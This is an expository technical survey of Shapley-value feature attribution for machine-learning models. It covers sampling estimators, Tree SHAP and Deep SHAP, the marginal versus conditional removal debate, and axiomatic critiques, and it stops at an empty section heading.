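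The Shapley kernel gives the same weight to a mask that keeps one feature as to a mask that removes one. With ten features, each of these masks has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's kernel gives more weight to masks that remove few features, so what a feature does on its own has almost no effect on the fit. LIME also has no constraint that makes its attributions add up, and its limit of *K* features sets the attributions of all the others to zero. For these reasons, its default settings do not generally produce Shapley values. Equal weights gave the right coefficients for the sickness score only because the score has two features.

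The Shapley kernel removes the need to choose a kernel width, but it also drops LIME's restriction to a neighbourhood of the input. The regression must fit the empty mask exactly, even though that mask is the furthest from the input. SHAP values therefore do not describe how the model behaves for small changes to the input.

### Estimating Shapley values for any model

The exact calculation needs the model's score for all 2<sup>*d*</sup> subsets of the *d* features, and each score may require several runs of the model if removing features means averaging over replacement values. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no exact method that is fast for every model.

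Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features instead of trying every order. For each order, it starts with every feature removed and restores them one by one, recording how much each one changes the prediction. A single order gives one contribution for every feature and takes about *d* runs of the model. The average over orders is correct in expectation, but its noise shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

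For the sickness score, a single random order gives one symptom +5 and the other −3, each wrong by 4. Averaging these values with those from the reversed order removes the error. Chen and colleagues call this antithetic sampling and report that it does nearly as well as the best of several more complicated schemes.

Kernel SHAP draws random masks with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and solves the constrained regression on those masks. Every score helps estimate every attribution, whereas a step in permutation sampling gives the contribution of only one feature. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on a decision tree that used all 10 of its features and another that used only 3 of 100, repeating the estimates 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP was more accurate for the same number of model runs, especially with a penalty on large weights. LIME's values could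 differ considerably from the Shapley values.

The SHAP software adds two refinements. When it draws a mask, it also runs the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the features that the first one removes. And if it has enough model runs to try every mask of a certain size, it does so instead of sampling them at random. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) reports experiments in which pairing opposite masks alone cut the error of the paper's own regression method by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

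Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps so much. They split the value function into an odd part, which changes sign when the kept and removed features swap places, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(D\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(D\setminus S)}{2}.$$

They prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. For the sickness score, the odd part is −1 with no symptoms, 0 with either symptom alone and 1 with both. This equals −1 + fever + cough, so both Shapley values are +1. The score of 5 for a single symptom is entirely in the even part, so changing it to 50 doesn't affect the Shapley values. Paired masks let the regression separate the two parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the estimates.

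Kernel SHAP with paired masks can be exact without trying every set. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved this in *Shapley Values* for value functions whose features interact only in pairs, as fever and cough do. Fumagalli and colleagues extended the analysis to interactions among larger groups, where an ordinary linear fit is no longer exact but a more flexible one can be.

### Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

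The structure of some models makes sampling unnecessary. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Decision trees are more complicated, but a tree's output depends only on which leaf the input reaches, and the path to a leaf usually involves few features.

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) presented Tree SHAP, which uses this fact, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) developed the method further. If *S* contains the feature at a split, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the input. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. Doing this separately for every set would still take exponential time, so Tree SHAP goes through the tree once and tracks,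 for each set size, the proportion of sets that reach each leaf.

Tree SHAP takes on the order of *TLD*<sup>2</sup> steps, where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in a tree and *D* the maximum depth. For 100 trees of depth 4, with at most 16 leaves each, *TLD*<sup>2</sup> is 25,600. The number of steps does not depend directly on the number of features, while the direct calculation for 100 features would involve about 10<sup>30</sup> sets of features. Tree SHAP can process each tree separately and add the results because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' Shapley values.

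Older methods for trees credited each feature with the change in the average score along the path the input takes. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) compares this to using only one order of the features. Suppose the four kinds of patient are equally common and a tree splits on fever first. The average score along the path goes from 3 to 3.5 and then to 2, so fever gets +0.5 and cough gets −1.5. A tree that splits on cough first can give each patient the same score as the first tree does, but fever then gets −1.5 and cough gets +0.5. Tree SHAP gives each symptom −0.5 for both trees.

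Tree SHAP uses no random sampling, but it is exact only for certain value functions. Chen and colleagues distinguish two versions. The interventional version exactly computes averages over a chosen set of examples. The path-dependent version, described above, uses the tree's branches to approximate conditional expectations, and this approximation can be biased.

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It adapts DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, such as the average input. For each small component of the network, Deep SHAP computes a multiplier by dividing the component's attribution by the change in its input. It then multiplies these together, working back from the output to the features. This is much faster than running the network on thousands of masks, but chaining together the components' Shapley values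 does not always give the Shapley values of the whole network.

Deep SHAP can get Shapley values wrong even for a single unit. Suppose the unit computes max(0, *a* + 2*b* − 2), with a reference of *a* = *b* = 0 and an input of *a* = *b* = 1. The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Deep SHAP starts with the sum inside the unit, which rises from −2 to 1, with *a* contributing 1 of the 3 points and *b* the other 2. The output rises by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3, and *a* gets 1/3 while *b* gets 2/3. These values add up to the correct total, and running Deep SHAP again would give the same values, so neither check would reveal the mistake.

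### How accurate the estimates are

Deep SHAP's mistake in this example is an estimation error. Explanation error, by contrast, is the gap between what an explanation implies the model will do and what the model actually does. For the sickness score, four runs of the model give the exact Shapley values, so there is no estimation error. But a reader who used the attributions to predict the score for fever alone would get 1 instead of 5. More sampling reduces estimation error but cannot correct this explanation error.

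Sampling methods can estimate Shapley values with large errors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) introduces a method that computes the values almost exactly for models with a certain product structure, and these values can be used to check the sampled estimates. The paper does this for four text classifiers with 5,000 features each, measuring the largest error on any feature as a percentage of the text's largest attribution. With 1,000 samples, the typical error ranged across datasets from 10% to 43% for Kernel SHAP and from 16% to 84% for a method that samples contributions directly. Errors of this size could easily change which words appear most important.

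Musco and Witter recently made the estimates more accurate. They observed that Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large sets too often, so their Leverage SHAP picks a set size uniformly at random, then a random set of that size. They proved that, for a fixed tolerance and probability of failure, a number of model runs proportional to *d* log *d* is enough for the regression to come close to the best possible fit.

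Experiments with Leverage SHAP on eight datasets used tree models so that Tree SHAP could supply the correct values. On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP. On the Communities dataset, with ten model runs per feature, the mean squared error was 11.8% of the squared size of the true attributions for basic Kernel SHAP, 2.3% for the library's version and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. The library's existing refinements therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the basic method.

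The guarantee for Leverage SHAP becomes weaker when an additive function fits the value function poorly. Musco and Witter saw the same effect in practice for all the regression methods they tested. So a model with strong interactions is harder to describe with one number per feature, and those numbers are also harder to estimate.

When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, nobody had proved a comparable guarantee for Kernel SHAP with a limited number of samples. Tyler Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved one in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, which covers both Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP. They also report better results than the Kernel SHAP library on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) analyses when the leading term of the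 error dominates the rest. Under its assumptions, on the order of *d* log<sup>4</sup> *d* samples are enough for Kernel SHAP and *d* log<sup>2</sup> *d* for Leverage SHAP. For 100 features, the logarithmic factors are about 450 and 21. The sample sizes are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they do not mean that Kernel SHAP needs 20 times as many samples in practice.

Another approach is to learn an approximation of the value function and compute the approximation's Shapley values. Witter and colleagues fit decision trees to the sampled scores, compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, and use sampling to estimate a correction for the trees' errors. In the best cases, the error was 11 times lower than for permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than for Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than for Leverage SHAP. But with few samples, the trees fit badly and Kernel SHAP did better.

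Fumagalli and colleagues also use trees, but only to find important interactions, which they then include in a regression on the odd part of the value function. They compared this method, OddSHAP, with ten others, using about 100 model runs per feature. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of these methods on four tasks:

| Method | DistilBERT, a language model (14 features) | Cancer (30 features) | NHANES, health data (79 features) | Crime (101 features) |
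|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.75 |
| Trees with correction (Witter and colleagues) | 3.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 4.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.13 |

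Errors can be compared only within a column because the scores have different scales. OddSHAP had the best average rank, but the corrected trees did better on the language model. On the cancer data, the corrected trees did worse than ordinary permutation sampling, so the best estimator depends on the model.

All these methods choose their sets without regard to which features seem uncertain. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, use the scores seen so far to choose the next pair of opposite masks. Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for every mask and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then picks the pair expected to give the most information about the Shapley values. They tested it on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features. On the 14 tasks that allowed the full range of sample sizes, from 256 to 8,192, it had the lowest average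 error at every size. It sometimes needed about half as many model runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

Choosing the masks also takes time. ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, an earlier adaptive method, with similar accuracy overall, but it still took about 15 minutes to choose 8,192 masks on the larger tasks. If one run of the model takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. ShapleyOG is worthwhile when a run takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. On a few tasks with at most 20 features, non-adaptive methods were more accurate, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why.

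### The 2017 tests with people and digits

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP gives better explanations than other methods. Besides asking 30 people to divide the sickness score, they asked 52 others to divide a prize. They recruited both groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The second group read about three men who took a quiz and won money based on the highest score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so together they won $5.

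The Shapley values for the prize are $3 for the best player, $2 for the second-best and $0 for the third. If the best player comes first, he adds $5 and the second-best adds nothing. If the second-best comes first, he adds $4 and the best adds only $1. The third player never adds anything. Across the two tests, people's most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

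The premise was that a good explanation matches the one given by people who understand the model, so both tests measured how people assign credit. In the quiz, participants divided a prize, which is the kind of problem Shapley designed his rule for. The participants did not have to predict a model's behaviour from attributions such as +1 and +1.

Lundberg and Lee also tested the explanations on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They tried to turn an 8 into a 3 by masking up to 20% of the image, using each method's attributions to choose the pixels, and measured the change in the log odds between the two digits. They concluded from 20 random images that methods worked better when they estimated SHAP values more accurately. One example was a new version of DeepLIFT, which was closer to Shapley values than the original. This test is more relevant to faithfulness than the survey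 because its outcome depends on the network. But it covers only one pair of digits, and the comparison was uneven because SHAP and LIME explained the network's output, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of an earlier layer.

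## What it means to remove a feature

The sickness model has a score for every set of kept features, but a model that predicts income from age and education cannot run on education alone. To remove age, we still have to fill in the age column, and the attributions depend on what we fill it with. Sarpong and Commey say this choice of value function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

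### Four definitions

Let *f* be the model, *x* the input, *S* the set of kept features and *S̄* the set of removed ones. The simplest option is a fixed replacement value. Removed features take their values from one reference input *r*, such as a row of zeros or of averages:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal removal draws the replacements from the data and averages the resulting scores:

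$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here *X* is a random row of the data. The replacement values come from real rows but don't depend on the kept features, so, as with LIME, the result can be a ten-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

Conditional removal only uses replacements that fit the kept values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

When conditional removal replaces work experience but keeps age at ten, the replacement value is almost always zero. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same scores.

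The last option is retraining. For each set *S*, a separate model *f<sub>S</sub>* is trained on only the kept features, and its prediction gives the score *v*(*S*) = *f<sub>S</sub>*(*x<sub>S</sub>*). This needs no replacement values, but *d* features require 2<sup>*d*</sup> models, and nearly all the scores come from models other than the one being explained.

LIME replaces removed words and image patches with fixed values. For tables, it draws a value for each column separately, which breaks the links among the removed columns and between them and the kept ones. RISE also uses a fixed value, dimming removed pixels to zero.

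The definition of SHAP values uses conditional removal. To make the calculation practical, Lundberg and Lee assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Kernel SHAP therefore uses marginal removal. They also mention replacing each removed feature with its average, a further shortcut that is exact for linear models. As a result, people use the name "SHAP values" for both the conditional and the marginal versions, which can differ widely when features are correlated.

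### A feature the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the two can differ. In a version of its example, a model has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and returns *x*<sub>1</sub>. In the data, *x*<sub>2</sub> always equals *x*<sub>1</sub>, and both have a mean of 0. For the input to be explained, both equal 1.

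| Kept features | Score with marginal removal | Score with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is kept alone. Marginal removal draws *x*<sub>1</sub> from the whole dataset, where its average is 0. Conditional removal sets *x*<sub>1</sub> to 1, the only value it can take when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1.

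Under marginal removal, *x*<sub>1</sub> raises the score by 1 whether it comes first or second, so the attributions are 1 and 0. Under conditional removal, whichever feature comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are 1/2 and 1/2, even though the model never reads *x*<sub>2</sub>. Retraining would also give 1/2 and 1/2 if a model trained on *x*<sub>2</sub> alone learned to return *x*<sub>2</sub>.

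Sundararajan and Najmi had already made this criticism in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). They proposed a Dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for any feature that never changes the model's output. A Shapley value can break this axiom because Shapley's similar rule, that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, applies to the value function *v*, not to the model *f*. Under conditional removal, adding *x*<sub>2</sub> to the empty set raises *v* from 0 to 1, so *x*<sub>2</sub> contributes to *v*.

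Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give a less abstract example. A moving company uses a model to score job applicants. Of these, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. One model recommends all men and nobody else. Another recommends only men who lift well. The table gives the attributions for a man who lifts well, who scores 1 with both models:

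| How removed features get their values | Recommends all men: male / lifting | Recommends men who lift well: male / lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.028 / 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.10 / 0 | 0.050 / 0.450 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.10 / 0 | 0.075 / 0.475 |
| All values equally likely | 0.50 / 0 | 0.375 / 0.375 |

These values are exact, so the differences between them are not due to sampling noise. For the model that recommends all men, conditional removal gives lifting as much credit as sex. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the model uses lifting ability.

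Marginal removal gives lifting nine times as much credit as being male in the other model, even though that model treats its two inputs in the same way. This is because 90% of applicants are men, so being male does little to set this applicant apart from the average. Sundararajan and Najmi regard a similar asymmetry as a violation of Shapley's symmetry axiom. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its mean should get more credit for a prediction that is far from the mean. Their reply seems right if the question is why the score differs from the average, which is what SHAP values are meant to explain.

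### The program's inputs and the world's features

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal in general. They start by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. A person's age affects their work experience, but changing the number in the age column does not change the number in the experience column. The input numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations in the world.

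The next premise is that measuring a cause's effect requires setting it, not just observing it. If two inputs share a common cause, observing a high value of one makes a high value of the other more likely. The change in the expected output then mixes the effects of both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" operator to represent setting a variable. When someone sets the inputs in *S* and the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, the expected output is

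$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \,\big|\, do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal formula. For this reason, many papers call the resulting attributions "interventional". Janzing and colleagues conclude that Kernel SHAP's supposed approximation was the right quantity all along, and that researchers who try to improve it by estimating conditional averages are making it worse.

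The conclusion follows if an explanation should describe what the program does with its inputs. Their experiments add little support because they used linear models and compared each method's attribution with the feature's coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. That product is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so conditional removal was bound to do worse.

### The case for realistic inputs

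Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from Lundberg and Lee's definition instead. For someone who knows only the kept features, the conditional average is the guess at the score that minimises expected squared error. On this view, ignoring correlations between features is a mistake, and it is common because real features are rarely independent.

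They tested this on a linear model with three equally correlated features. Kernel SHAP worked well when the features were independent, but all the alternatives beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. However, they used conditional Shapley values as the "true" values, so their test has the same weakness as the one by Janzing and colleagues, who also measured error against their own definition.

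Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object to marginal removal for a reason that does not depend on how SHAP is defined. Marginal removal combines feature values from different examples, and when features are correlated, the results often don't resemble anything in the training data. A model may behave differently on altered inputs than on real ones, so an explanation built from altered inputs can misdescribe the model.

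Their best evidence is a test with outliers. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. An explanation of an outlier passed if it gave the five mismatched features the five largest attributions. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer failed with conditional removal.

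Frye and colleagues found that this happens because splicing a point whose features are near 0 with one whose features are near 1 produces a mixture, which the detector treats as an outlier. The comparison inputs were therefore often outliers themselves, even when the five mismatched features had been removed. Marginal removal correctly reflected the detector's behaviour on these mixtures, but someone who asks why a point was flagged wants to know how it differs from normal points.

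A further premise is that two models with the same output on every realistic input should get the same explanation. Suppose a second model returns *x*<sub>2</sub> instead of *x*<sub>1</sub> in the duplicated-feature example. Its output matches the first model's on all real data, but marginal removal gives *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> attributions of 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. Conditional removal gives 1/2 and 1/2 for both models. Janzing and colleagues would see the marginal result as correct, because the two models do read different inputs. The main disagreement is over this premise, and no experiment can settle it.

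Frye and colleagues also compared both rules with retraining. They predicted whether someone had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about drug use, training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers. They used the forests' accuracy as the value function. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the conditional values, averaged over the data, for a single forest trained on all ten answers. Conditional removal therefore shows which features carry information about the label, at least when the model is good. This makes it useful for studying data but less informative about any particular model.

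### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither rule is best in general. It calls marginal removal "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, and conditional removal "true to the data" because it shares credit among correlated features. For example, in the linear model *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>3</sub>, where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and each has an input value of 1, the marginal attributions are always 1, 2 and 3. If only *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are correlated, with correlation ρ, the conditional attributions are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so the last two both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

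Their example of when to use marginal removal is a bank's loan model. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by attribution. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in rank order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For this kind of model, the result follows from the algebra, because a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the log odds of default fall when that feature is replaced with its average. The experiment still shows that someone who wants to change the model's output needs to know which inputs the model uses.

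For the opposite case, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response from the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to use one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal found more of the 40 genes than marginal removal did. A biologist would want this result, since a gene can matter to the disease even if the regression used a correlated gene instead.

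Marginal removal found the genes about as well, however, when the model was an Elastic Net regression, which shares weight among correlated features during training. The regression took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. If the model is only a means of studying the data, it may be better to change the model than the explanation.

The distinction also helps with fairness. Merrick and Taly's hiring example shows that conditional removal can blur a model's direct use of sex. But conditional removal can also show that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic it never receives. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional removal gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs, while marginal removal gave it zero. Both results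 are useful to an auditor who knows that marginal removal measures direct use and conditional removal can also pick up indirect dependence.

The purpose of an explanation settles much of the dispute, but not Frye and colleagues' objection about unrealistic inputs. All the models in the 2020 comparison were linear, and a linear model follows the same rule on spliced inputs as on real ones, whereas a neural network may not. Someone who wants an explanation that is true to a neural network must still decide whether to explain its behaviour on inputs that never occur.

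Neither rule shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore prefer the name "marginal" to "interventional", because the intervention changes the model's input, not the real-world feature it represents. *Null importance* (2026) likewise distinguishes causal relevance, where intervening on a feature changes the outcome's distribution, from statistical association and usefulness for prediction. *cc-Shapley* (2026) proposes a Shapley value that uses interventions on the other features, but the quantities it needs are harder to obtain than ordinary conditional averages. Such methods usually require a causal diagram of the features, which is unavailable in most applications.

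### What each choice costs

Using a fixed replacement value takes the least computation, with one model run per mask, but the choice of value can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the replacement for each. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, the predictions stay the same but his gender gets an attribution of −10. Using averages avoids this problem but creates a person who is half male and half female. In a photograph, any patch that already matches the replacement colour gets no attribution.

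Marginal removal avoids reliance on a single reference. Merrick and Taly prove that a marginal attribution is the average of the attributions obtained by using each row of the data as the reference. This average can be noisy. For a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour, they used 100 random reference rows and got a 95% confidence interval of −36 to 15 for the attribution to the hour of the day. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1.

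Even the precise average was misleading, because the hour's positive and negative attributions cancelled out. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with single rows. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread of the attributions and choosing reference rows to suit the question. For a rejected loan applicant, income had an attribution of 0.00 in a comparison with all applicants and 0.02 in a comparison with accepted ones. The average predicted risk of default was 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones, so the attributions in the second comparison had to account for a larger difference.

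Conditional removal avoids unrealistic inputs only if the conditional averages are accurate, and these are hard to estimate. Looking up matching rows rarely works because, as Chen, Covert and colleagues point out, a dataset may contain only one person who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Aas and colleagues instead assume a convenient distribution, such as the normal, or give more weight to rows similar to the input. Their experiments suggested that weighting similar rows works well when few features are kept, but an assumed distribution works better when many are kept.

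Frye and colleagues tried two kinds of neural network. One generates realistic replacements for the removed features. The other, a surrogate, learns to predict the original model's score directly from the kept features. On the drug data, the mean squared error in predicting the model's score from partial inputs was 0.0634 for marginal removal, 0.0536 for the generator and 0.0441 for the surrogate. The surrogate's error was close to the lowest possible, 0.0436.

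They could calculate that limit only because the data had ten yes-or-no features. On handwritten digits, the surrogate's error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0448 for marginal removal, but nobody knows how much lower it could go. A user of conditional attributions must therefore trust a second model, and often cannot check how much of the explanation comes from that model's mistakes. Tree SHAP's path-dependent version avoids a second model, but on the drug data its results were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones.

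Covert and colleagues' survey of removal-based explanations found that many methods besides Shapley values involve the same choice. Correlated features also make the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression hard to interpret. Marginal and conditional attributions always have the same total, which is the model's score for the full input minus its average score, and differ only in how they divide that total among the features. As a partial remedy, Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the attributions of strongly dependent features and reporting one number for the group. In the duplicated-feature example, the pair then gets 1 under either rule. Groups that are correlated with each other can still get different totals under the two rules, but the explanation no longer has to divide credit between features that the data cannot separate.

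## Whether Shapley values identify the features that matter

Even when features are independent and the dispute over removal disappears, it is unclear whether exact Shapley values tell a reader what most readers want to know, namely which features mattered to the prediction. The case for SHAP runs roughly like this:

1. A good explanation satisfies the Shapley axioms.
2. Only the Shapley value satisfies them.
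3. So the Shapley values show which features matter.

The second step is the uniqueness theorem, which holds once the value function is fixed. Critics dispute whether its axioms suit explanations and whether the conclusion follows even if they do.

### What the axioms require

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use more traditional axioms than Lundberg and Lee, but these lead to the same values. They object mainly to additivity, which requires the attributions for the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of their separate attributions. Additivity is natural for a forest whose score is a sum over trees. But in general the sum of two value functions has no obvious meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

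Without additivity, a method could split the total equally among all features that contribute anything. That would be useless for a linear model, because a feature that moved the score by 100 points would get the same number as one that moved it by 1. Kumar and colleagues therefore accept that additivity is needed for additive models, but argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for other models.

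Their example is a model that multiplies *d* independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is missing, the expected product is 0, so every feature gets the same share, *f*(*x*)/*d*. With two inputs of 10 and 0.1, the score is 1 and each input gets 1/2. But increasing the first input by 1 raises the score to only 1.1, while increasing the second by 1 raises it to 11. Equal credit is a reasonable way to divide the score, since the expected score is 0 if either input is missing, but it is a poor guide to how the score would change if an input changed.

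The axioms also leave open which columns count as features. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the attribution of another. Suppose the patient's record has a second column that repeats the cough, and keeping either column is enough to reveal the cough, as under conditional removal. In a third of the orders, fever comes before both cough columns and adds 5. In the rest it comes after at least one of them and changes the score by −3. Its Shapley value is now

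$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac13\cdot 5+\tfrac23\cdot(-3) = -\tfrac13,$$

when it was +1 before. Each cough column gets 7/6. Adding these together gives 7/3, not the original 1, so reporting a group total afterwards does not undo the change. The two columns have to count as one feature from the start. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree for this reason, if only one of them includes a column that perfectly tracks a protected characteristic.

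*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If so, agreement between methods that share those axioms is weak evidence that they have found the right features.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva constructed functions whose exact Shapley values conflict with a logical test of relevance. They were challenging the way people often read a Shapley value near zero, as meaning that a feature had no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers read near-zero values this way when examining which eligibility criteria affected patients' survival.

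The test looks for sets of features that settle the prediction. A set *S* is sufficient if the model gives the same prediction whenever the features in *S* keep their current values, whatever values the others take:

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S.$$

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the test uses only minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

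Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, give a small counterexample. The model has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with a score of 1. As long as *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1, the score is 1 whatever *x*<sub>2</sub> is. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {*x*<sub>1</sub>}, which makes *x*<sub>1</sub> relevant and *x*<sub>2</sub> irrelevant. The value function averages the score over the rows that match the kept features:

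| Kept features | Matching scores | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1, 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values follow from the two possible orders:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\,(1-1)=\tfrac14.$$

The relevant feature, *x*<sub>1</sub>, gets a Shapley value of 0, and the irrelevant feature, *x*<sub>2</sub>, gets all the credit. Keeping *x*<sub>1</sub> raises the expected score by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its effects cancel. The credit for *x*<sub>2</sub> comes entirely from its effect when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0, but *x*<sub>1</sub> is not 0 in this input.

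The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. If the first two scores in the table are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, *x*<sub>1</sub> still gets a Shapley value of 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets α. Setting α to 1,000 would not change the score of any input in which *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva later proved, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), that Boolean functions with any number of variables can have irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones. Some of the early examples were open to objection because they averaged class labels as if these were quantities. In one, a decision tree had the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. The relevant feature got a Shapley value of 0, and the two irrelevant ones got 0.083 and −0.5. Renaming a class would have changed these values without meaningfully changing the classifier. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024)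 avoids this objection by using regression models, some of them Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how fast their output can change.

These examples show that a feature with a Shapley value of zero can still be relevant. They provide little evidence about how often a trained model produces such a zero, because the researchers chose the scores to make the effects cancel. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to future research to determine how common such functions are.

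### Whether relevance is the right test

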